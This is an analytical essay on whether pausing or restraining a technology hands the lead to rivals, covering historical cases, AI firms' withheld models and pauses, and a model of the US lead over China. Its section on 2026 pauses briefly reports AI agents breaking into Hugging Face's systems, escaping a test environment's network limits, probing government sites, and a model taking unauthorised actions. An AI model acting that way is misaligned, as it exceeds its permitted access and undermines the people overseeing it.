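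### Six explanations

One explanation is that rivals filled the gap when they **already had the skill**. Encryption fits this well, because foreign companies already knew how to build products that the Americans were not free to export. Heritable gene editing fits less well, because many laboratories and clinics had the means, yet nobody is known to have taken over from He Jiankui. The Soviet Union also fits poorly, because it expanded its biological weapons programme while its genetics was backward, though it took until about 1990 to develop genetically modified weapons. Skill seems to affect how soon a rival can respond more than whether it tries.

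Perhaps **the rival wanted the technology for its own reasons**. The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, and the scientists who later lobbied to expand it wanted money for molecular biology. This explanation accounts for a rival's growth but weakens the substitution premise, because the rival would have done much of the work even without the other side's restraint. It fits chips less well, because export controls gave Chinese internet companies a new reason to buy from Huawei.

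In chips, **the restrained party and its allies controlled an input that rivals needed**. Chinese factories cannot buy EUV machines, so they cannot make as many accelerators as Huawei could sell. Heritable gene editing is again an exception, since no country controlled anything a rival needed and rivals still did not fill the gap. Control can also weaken over time. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) cites Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century. Smugglers took the designs abroad, and industries developed in Europe and the United States. How long control of an input delays rivals probably depends on how hard the input is to copy, and an EUV machine is much harder to copy than a loom.

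**Relocation** explains much of the stem cell case, in which other funders kept most of the work in the country. But moving can achieve very little, as in the insulin case, where both university teams failed abroad.

When people can easily get round a restraint at home, the country keeps most of its lead, but the restraint does correspondingly little to slow the technology. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, a survey of attempts to control technology, counts the stem cell funding limit among the less successful ones because private and state money kept the field going. That money is also a large part of why the United States stayed in front.

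The length of a policy is a poor measure of how long the restrained party actually does less, though defenders of a pause often stress that it would be short or reversible. The recombinant DNA pause lasted two years, and American companies went on to lead commercial biotechnology. But the encryption limits lasted for most of a decade, and the United States still kept its lead in software. In stem cells, American output began to recover in 2004, five years before Obama lifted the limit.

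The remaining explanation is **payoff**, meaning that rivals fill a gap when they stand to gain from the technology. Human cloning supports this explanation. After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton declared a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning research. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that writers in the magazine WIRED thought a privately funded "rogue lab" or China would clone humans instead. Bans on human cloning seem to have held, and Sandberg attributes this to very low demand.

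Biological weapons do not fit the simplest form of the payoff explanation well. The Soviet Union got little visible benefit from its programme, but its generals hoped for an advantage in war, and its biologists gained institutes and budgets. The decision depends on the payoff that the people making it expect for themselves, which may have little to do with what the technology is worth to their country.

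Expected payoff best distinguishes the cases in which a capable rival acted from those in which it did not. Someone was willing to pay for strong encryption, accelerators and Soviet anthrax. Hardly anyone was willing to pay for an edited embryo, and Europe's cancelled field trials left American seed companies with no new customers. But we cannot tell from payoff alone whether a rival acted *because* of the restraint. To judge that, it is most useful to ask whether the restraint removed a supplier on whom the buyers had depended.

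### Surveys of technologies that people did not pursue

Several researchers have collected examples of valuable technologies that people delayed or never built. Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) informally lists cases where she guessed that concern about safety or ethics had made progress drastically slower than it could have been. The list includes recombinant DNA, GM food, human cloning, nuclear energy and a good deal of medical research. One entry is the vaccine against strep A bacteria. American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

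Grace also thinks that minor obstacles can hold a technology back for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". The penicillin example only partly supports this, because nobody chose that delay, so it is weak evidence of how a rival would respond to a gap it could see.

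AI Impacts, a research group that published Grace's essay, has studied the question more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then chose promising ones to investigate. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated and about a dozen it has not yet examined.

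| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Resistance since | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, which would cool the planet deliberately | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments needed first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the US, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it |
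| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | 1974 | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from the three cases that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when enforceable regulation backs them, and that scientists have unusual influence while a field is young. When the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years, which suggests that the taboo had been holding back researchers who were already interested. It also concludes that limits on use can slow development. US nuclear regulation raised construction costs, so companies built fewer plants and learned less about how to build them cheaply.

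The greatest doubt about this group of cases is how much the potential developers themselves stood to gain. A COVID-19 vaccine that arrived a month earlier would have been worth a great deal to the world, but demand was not changing quickly enough for Pfizer or Moderna to capture much of that value. The gain that tempted developers in these cases may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. This matters for the race argument because a rival fills a gap for what it can gain itself.

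Maas has the longest list. Maas described it in an online comment as a survey of about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis. His essay on restraint, which also appeared as Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), sorts examples by cause, and many of the causes have nothing to do with danger:

- Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.
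- Political or bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the early Soviet missile force.
- A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for something like an internet.
- Early investment in other kinds of computing may have delayed neural networks, the basis of modern AI, by decades.

Maas finds real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. He still thinks the record of restraint is better than one would predict from rational self-interest, and better than many people expected at the time.

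These surveys are good evidence against the claim that somebody will always build a valuable technology. They are much weaker evidence about whether rivals fill the gap, because none of them measures what a rival did after one party stopped. Most relevantly, Grace observes that countries with quite different cultures often settled on similar caution, in many cases without a treaty. Where that happens, premise 1 of the race argument is false, since the supposed rivals are holding back too. The recombinant DNA pause and the reaction to He Jiankui both fit this pattern. But each country needs its own reasons for such caution, and the Soviet leadership did not share Nixon's view of biological weapons.

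Sandberg's survey comes closest to predicting when restraint will hold. He finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. Encryption software fits this pattern because it was easy to copy and hide. The Soviet programme fits less well because it was enormous and expensive but stayed largely hidden.

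### Were these technologies less tempting than AI?

Many people object that such cases offer little evidence about AI because the stakes were lower. One commenter on *Efficacy of AI activism*, a post that counts Europe's halt on GM crops among past successes, argues that none of the post's examples faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers saw none of them as uniquely important to national competitiveness.

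Barnett and colleagues, who work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make the argument in more detail. They accept that governments have restrained nuclear energy, but say this was easy because coal, gas and hydroelectric power do nearly the same job. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because these have no close substitute, and many countries built them. They accept human cloning as a counterexample, but a weak one, since a country would wait decades for any competitive advantage. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains.

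The biological weapons case supports them in one respect, because American officials did not think they were giving up anything irreplaceable. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas concedes that past unilateral restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker in AI.

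Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the test of decisive advantage is unfalsifiable, because whenever people forgo a technology, a determinist can say it must not have been decisive. The criticism is fair when someone judges the advantage after the fact, but anyone can avoid the problem by estimating the value first, as AI Impacts tries to do. Its figures show that people have resisted technologies worth trillions of dollars to society, but not that any single company or government turned down a gain of that size for itself.

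Grace challenges the idea that AI offers such an advantage. She argues that if building a system would probably kill the people who built it, they gain nothing by finishing first, and a rival who understood this would have no reason to fill the gap. Her argument works only if rivals share her estimate of the danger. When she modelled a milder version, in which building AI carries a 50% chance of disaster, each side did best by copying the other, so both mutual restraint and a race were stable.

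*Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. This is a reasonable answer to people who think governments never give up profitable technology, but a weaker one to the race argument, because domestic rules do not bind foreign companies.

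The objection is also narrower than it first appears. Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody can keep a transformative technology from arriving eventually, but they grant that bans can delay it, and supporters of a pause are mostly asking for a delay. Encryption, one of Barnett and colleagues' examples, shows that a technology can spread without leadership changing hands. American controls failed to stop strong encryption from spreading, but the United States remained the leading software producer while it spread.

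### Limits of the comparison

Nine rows are too few to separate six explanations, especially since several tend to apply together. The recombinant DNA pause was short, shared and led by the scientists who knew the field best, and any of these could have protected the American lead. The Soviet Union had an existing programme, its own motives, a government willing to pay and a treaty without inspectors. The rows are also not fully independent. Insulin and recombinant DNA belong to the same episode, the United States is the restrained party in most of the table, and China is the main rival only in the chip case.

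Reasonable people could also disagree with many of the entries. Someone who cares most about the Chinese market would say that leadership in chips has already moved. Sandberg lists biological weapons among the more successful restraints because a strong taboo seems to have limited their spread, whereas here they count as the clearest case of a rival taking the lead. Both descriptions are accurate, since one is about how far the weapons spread and the other is about who led. Causes are even harder to code. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries could explain much of it.

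A cleaner test would compare two countries that differed in only one respect. The closest match is the United States and Germany in stem cell research, where private money could make up for the American funding limit but not for the German ban. The contrast supports the relocation explanation, but differences other than the law may also have mattered.

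## AI companies that held back, and what competitors did

Since 2022, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each withheld a model or stopped some of their own training. The competitor best placed to gain was usually another American company. These cases are therefore useful for testing whether a company that holds back gives up leadership to other companies, but they provide very little evidence about whether American restraint would give it to China.

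In some of these cases, the company withheld a finished product, which mainly risked sales, while in others it halted research, which delayed work on the next model.

### Google before ChatGPT

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2022, Google had LaMDA, a conversational model fluent enough to convince one of the company's engineers, Blake Lemoine, that it was sentient. That May, Google put a limited public version in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but it had no general chatbot available when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Google had continued its research and was using transformers in its search engine. According to PPC Land, chief executive Sundar Pichai credits them with some of the biggest improvements in search quality of that period.

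Google's leaders have mostly attributed the delay to concerns about reputation and quality. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, said the company had similar capabilities but that its mistakes would have worse consequences because people have to trust what Google tells them (Newsio, 2022). Gizmodo reported that they also feared for the brand. In April 2026, Pichai said that the internal LaMDA had been "a lot more toxic" and that Google had perhaps set a higher bar for quality.

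Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was blunter in a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). He said that Google had been "too scared" to release chatbots because they "say dumb things", and that it had "messed up" by not taking the transformer seriously and not investing enough in computing power. Brin's account deserves more weight than Pichai's because it is less flattering to the company. Neither man mentioned losing control of AI or starting a race. Reputation seems to have been the main reason for the delay, though toxic answers are also a kind of safety problem. The underinvestment was a misjudgement rather than restraint.

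OpenAI gained immediately, with ChatGPT reaching a million users by early December 2022 and more than 100 million a month by the following April, according to Fortune (2023). Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, after a factual error in a Bard demonstration had wiped $100 billion off the company's market value.

How much Google's caution contributed to OpenAI's success is less clear. OpenAI would probably have launched ChatGPT anyway, so Google's absence gave it an open market more than a reason to do extra work. Brin pointed out that some of Google's own people, such as Ilya Sutskever, had gone to OpenAI, but Sutskever left in 2015, before Google had a chatbot to withhold, so withholding one can't explain his move. The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch* quotes Pichai as guessing that in some parallel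 universe Google shipped its chatbot "nine months later", though it is unclear what he was counting from. If he meant June 2022, when Lemoine's claims became public, the date would be March 2023, when Bard came out anyway.

Google needed more than two years to catch up. Pichai said outsiders began to see it as a frontier developer with Gemini 2.5, released in 2025. That November, analysts raved about its successor, Gemini 3, and in December OpenAI declared a "code red", its highest level of alert, to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). Brin credits the recovery to the chips, data centres and research that Google had been building up for more than a decade. Google lost the start of the consumer market by holding back the product, but it could recover because it had kept the research going.

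### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Anthropic had a clearer safety motive. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, then decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for TIME, reports that Dario Amodei worried a launch would set off a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after he decided this. Claude went on sale in March 2023.

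Most of this account comes from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in looking principled, but one early document supports him. In March 2023, long before the decision became part of the company's reputation, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained that the company was deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company worried only about quality would have had no reason to wait for others to catch up.

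Amodei has since said the delay was "very commercially expensive" and that "we probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that", in a podcast quoted by NDTV. Perrigo thinks it probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The loss is hard to verify. Anthropic had about 50 employees in 2022, and with so few people it might have struggled to serve 100 million users even if it had launched first.

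In return, Amodei said, "probably the world gained a few months". That is about the most it could have gained, since ChatGPT came out so soon after the decision. Whether those months were useful is a separate question. In 2024, he told Perrigo that he suspected he had done the right thing but it was "not totally clear-cut".

OpenAI launched the kind of product Anthropic had held back, and did so within months. The timing appears to fit the race argument, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI did more because Anthropic did less, as the substitution premise requires. More likely, both companies were working toward the same product, and the one that did not wait took the market.

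According to Amodei, the consumer lead has lasted. The technical lead was shorter-lived. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model available to the public. By the middle of that year, the company had raised more than $7 billion and had about 500 employees, so launching after a competitor evidently had not sent it into decline.

### The restricted release of Mythos

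On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put the model on sale. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that the company gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so that they could test the model against their own products first. The developer Willison (2026) agreed with the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

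Anthropic gave up sales by holding back Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model broadly outperformed the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic announced no plans to release it commercially. But Anthropic kept working and, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, released a public model, Claude Fable 5, and a restricted one, Mythos 5. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to another model, while Mythos 5 drops some of those safeguards for trusted partners. These details come from mythos.one, an unofficial guide, which also reports that Mythos Preview remained restricted to the partners.

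Anthropic therefore withheld the model's dangerous abilities for longer than the rest of the model. Most customers got access after nine weeks, but the hacking abilities are still available only to customers Anthropic has vetted.

Competitors had those nine weeks to offer the public a comparable model, but OpenAI, at least, does not seem to have been ready. It decided only on 7 August that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. The two companies measure such abilities differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Anthropic was far enough ahead to hold back a model for a while at little risk.

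### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI gave up more by holding back, because it stopped research. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, and OpenAI immediately halted some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters. On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company had slowed Astra, perhaps the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns.

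Eight days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The company began a second pause in September and then cancelled a release.

| Episode | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations and safety work |
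| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the latest models, and their use with tools | ChatGPT and the service that businesses build on |
| Cancelled release, late September | The launch of the latest model | Sales of existing models |

The total delay was longer than the first pause. When OpenAI announced that pause, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

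The September pause began after an agent escaped the network limits of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, but Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, adds that OpenAI would not restart the training run involved and would begin a new one with more safety measures. At least some of the work on that run was therefore lost, so the setback was longer than the 11 days of the pause.

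Little is public about how far the cancelled release set OpenAI back. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) estimated that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release had together set the company back "weeks to months".

### What Anthropic did meanwhile

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped. At the end of August or the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* had reported Anthropic as saying that it did not need to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with the pause. Perhaps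 the pause began after that report, or Anthropic considered it repair work rather than a slowdown.

The two companies did not coordinate their pauses, and neither had made its own conditional on the other's. But Anthropic was also holding back during OpenAI's pause, so the race argument's first premise, that rivals carry on unrestrained, was only partly true. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

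Anthropic still released a new product during or just after its own training pause. Claude Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Anthropic could release it because the pause covered unreleased models, and Fable 5.1 was presumably almost finished. A training halt doesn't affect what customers can buy until the next model is due.

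OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it cancelled the earlier launch. On 17 November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). American companies held the first two places, and Google, which had caught up with OpenAI a year earlier, ranked third or lower.

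OpenAI ranked second in November, but a single ranking cannot show whether it had fallen to that position. Anthropic may well have been ahead already, since it had announced Mythos Preview in April, months before OpenAI paused anything. It is also unclear whether Anthropic did any extra work because OpenAI had stopped, and nobody outside the two companies has the figures to calculate a substitution ratio. The ranking does rule out the stronger forecast that a company that pauses will drop out of the front rank, at least for pauses this short.

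### What a few weeks cannot show about a year

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. A company with a two-month lead would still be ahead after pausing for that long, but it would lose its lead in a 12-month pause even if no competitor sped up.

The short pauses also gave competitors almost no time to respond, since hiring researchers and securing more chips takes longer than two weeks. OpenAI's customers had no reason to leave because ChatGPT kept running. In a year-long pause, OpenAI's best public model would become outdated as competitors released new ones, giving customers a good reason to switch. Researchers might also leave rather than wait a year for a training run.

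Investors' expectations matter too. OpenAI said in September that it would resume once it had additional safeguards and that it expected to pause again as AI developed, so investors could treat such pauses as routine. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars, and that they seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers. A short pause may even help a company in that position, but a year without a new model probably would not.

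The older cases lasted longer but involved a different kind of restraint. Google had no public chatbot for about four months after ChatGPT appeared, and Anthropic held Claude back for most of a year, yet both could keep improving their models in private. Their recoveries are good evidence that a company can survive launching after a rival, but poor evidence about a company that stops training altogether, because it would have no better model to release when the pause ended.

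Working more slowly can also delay a company more than pausing does. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, a company could then do only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much of that work. Over a year, it would lose about two months of work, more than twice the length of both pauses together. This is an upper limit, because the monitoring does not cover everything OpenAI does and the company can buy more chips. But OpenAI has taken on the monitoring indefinitely, and the effect on its position will take longer to appear than the few weeks between October and the November ranking.

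## Estimating how long a pause the United States could afford

A pause by the whole American industry would probably last longer than OpenAI's did, and the main rival would be China. No past case is similar enough to show how long the United States could pause, but a rough estimate is possible from the size of the American lead, how fast China would progress during the pause, and how fast American companies could pull ahead again afterwards.

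### The American lead in months

Most recent estimates of the US lead in frontier models fall between six and nine months. Epoch AI's index puts the average lead since 2023 at seven months. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's former national security adviser, estimated about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A month later, the writer Dan Wang gave a range of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might reach nine.

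The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, has made the most careful measurement. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, on nine sets of problems in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It estimated each model's ability and each problem's difficulty together. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model looked only two months behind.

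The eight-month figure is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of the problems were not public, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to them. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 on a well-known science test (90% against 96%) but fell far behind on an unpublished test of translating code between programming languages (44% against 78%).

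Even a single index can yield different gaps, depending on how the models are compared. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can compare the Chinese model with the next American model above or below it, or fit a trend line to each country's models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, a group in which China is strong, trailed the best closed ones by 8 index points and an average of four months in early 2026. It also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months. Either the frontier rose unusually fast in early 2026, or counting from release to release gives a shorter gap than a trend line does.

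Some measures make the race look closer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched an American proprietary model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though it still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as finding that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by just 2.7% in March. That percentage does not convert directly into time, because if the leading models all score within a few percent of one another, 2.7% could represent weeks or half a year of work.

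The gap looks wider in cyberattack skills, which worry governments most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found an earlier Moonshot model significantly below the newest American ones. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the overall scores as 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

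Nearly all these figures compare models that companies have released. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, so a comparison of public models that month understated the American lead. Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that they seem to be moving away from open releases. It estimates that the American lead is "at least several months".

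### Chips, money and Chinese policy

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Parrack (2026) puts it at about 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. Wang puts it at about 7 to 1. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Why America Wins* that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. Differences of this size are unsurprising, since the estimates cover different years and nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips.

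The United States has nine times China's compute but leads by only seven months, partly because many companies share the American total. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5–10%, while DeepSeek had barely 1%. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls constrain a whole industry more than any one training run. A Chinese company can gather enough chips to train one strong model even if China has too few to serve it to everyone who wants it.

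Chinese companies also have less money. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in one year. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of $163 billion for each American company, again a ratio of 9 to 1.

The Chinese state makes up part of the difference. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the release of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. Reaching the frontier first may matter less to Beijing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government priorities are pushing Chinese developers toward other kinds of progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety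 Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander describes a similar "fast follow" plan in which China accepts a lag of a year or two in models, works on its chip supply for a decade, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner.

If that is China's plan, an American pause would not automatically make it work harder on frontier AI, because rivals in the earlier cases mostly acted when they expected to benefit. But a pause might convince Beijing that it could take the lead, and it could change its priorities within months.

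### How much China learns from American models

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

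Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic names distillation as one cause, alongside Chinese talent and loopholes in the export controls.

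Each of them has an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the models that others copy and wants tighter controls, while Chinese developers want credit for their own research. None of these sources estimates how much slower Chinese companies would have been without distillation. CAISI's results are consistent with DeepSeek V4 having copied American performance on familiar tasks better than the underlying ability, but ordinary tuning to public tests would produce the same pattern.

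Competitors also learn one another's "algorithmic secrets", the methods that make training more efficient. The AI Futures Project says these leak through published papers, model documentation, conversations with the model itself and researchers who change jobs. They leak in both directions, and between American companies as well, and the project says this is why all the big developers are within about a year of one another.

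Outright theft, by contrast, could close the gap at once. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal weights or secrets and erase much of that lead overnight, and notes that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state.

### The effect of a pause on the lead

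The basic calculation is short:

**gap after the pause = starting gap − (rival's monthly progress × length of the pause)**

One unit of progress is the amount the American frontier advances in a month at full speed. A rival at "full pace" advances one unit per month. Chinese developers must have roughly kept that pace since 2023, because the gap has stayed near seven months.

Suppose the United States is 7 months ahead of China and pauses for 6 months. Its lead would shrink to 1 month if China kept its full pace, or to 4 months if China progressed at half that pace. A longer pause would use up the lead after 7 months at full pace and 14 months at half pace.

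Suppose substitution speeds up Chinese companies by a quarter, as they respond to the pause by hiring the idle researchers and raising more money. They would then make 7.5 months of progress during a six-month pause, and the United States would go from 7 months ahead to half a month behind. The result also depends on the starting gap. If the gap is 4 months, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the United States would lose its lead in a six-month pause even if China did not speed up.

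### Why a follower may slow down near the frontier

Following is easier than leading because a follower knows which approaches worked, can train on the leader's outputs and can skip the leader's failed experiments. If American companies stop producing better models, followers will eventually lose these advantages. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that even a slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal.

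American progress would keep helping a rival after the pause began, because a rival seven months behind would still have seven months of it to absorb, some of it already public. Chinese companies might therefore keep their full pace until they were, say, three months behind, and then drop to half pace. In a six-month pause, they would close the gap by four months in the first four months and by one more in the last two, leaving the United States two months ahead.

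There are also reasons to doubt that they would slow down much:

- American companies would probably keep serving their existing models, so distillation could continue.
- The best American model at the start of the pause might be one that nobody outside the company had used. Releasing it during the pause would give followers fresh material.
- Chinese researchers make discoveries of their own. If distillation is only one factor among several, losing it would cost them only part of their speed.
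- A rival with nearly the best models can use them to speed up its own research.

### Winning back a lost lead

American companies would resume their research after the pause, and they have more chips than their Chinese rivals. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because more chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The speed advantage is roughly the square root of the compute advantage.

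If the American lab covers one month of progress per month, a Chinese lab working alone would cover 1/1.9, or 0.53. That is nearly the half pace of the earlier example. A six-month pause would then cost the United States 3.2 months of its lead and leave it 3.8 ahead. After the pause it would gain 0.47 months every month, so it would be seven months ahead again after 6.7 months. If the two sides' relative speed stays the same during and after the pause, the general rule is:

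**months needed to regain the lead = length of the pause ÷ (speed ratio − 1)**

Starting from level, a new seven-month lead would take about 15 months.

This result has a weakness. If American labs do research nearly twice as fast, the gap should have grown by about 17 months between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, but it stayed near seven months. American companies may have had a smaller compute advantage in the earlier years. Two other possible explanations have opposite implications for a pause. China may be making up the difference by copying, in which case it would slow down during a pause. Afterwards, the American lead would return to about seven months but would not grow much beyond that until the companies stopped the leaks. Alternatively, the true speed advantage may be much smaller than a factor of 1.9, in which case China would keep up its pace during the pause and the United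 States would regain its lost lead slowly or never.

So the most pessimistic figure for the pause should be paired with the most pessimistic figure for the recovery. The table shows the calculation for a 7-month lead and a 6-month pause.

| American research speed relative to an unaided rival | Rival's monthly progress | Lead after the pause | Time to regain 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 0.53 | 3.8 months | 6.7 months |
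| 1.5 times | 0.67 | 3 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 times | 0.83 | 2 months | 30 months |
| Equal | 1 | 1 month | Never |

Parrack discusses several objections that would move the United States down this table, including the possibility that China pools its compute while American companies cannot. In one such scenario from the AI Futures Project, China gathers two-thirds of its chips into one national effort with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15–20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. Under the square-root relation, American research would then be 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as China's, and recovering from a six-month pause would take roughly 15 to 27 months.

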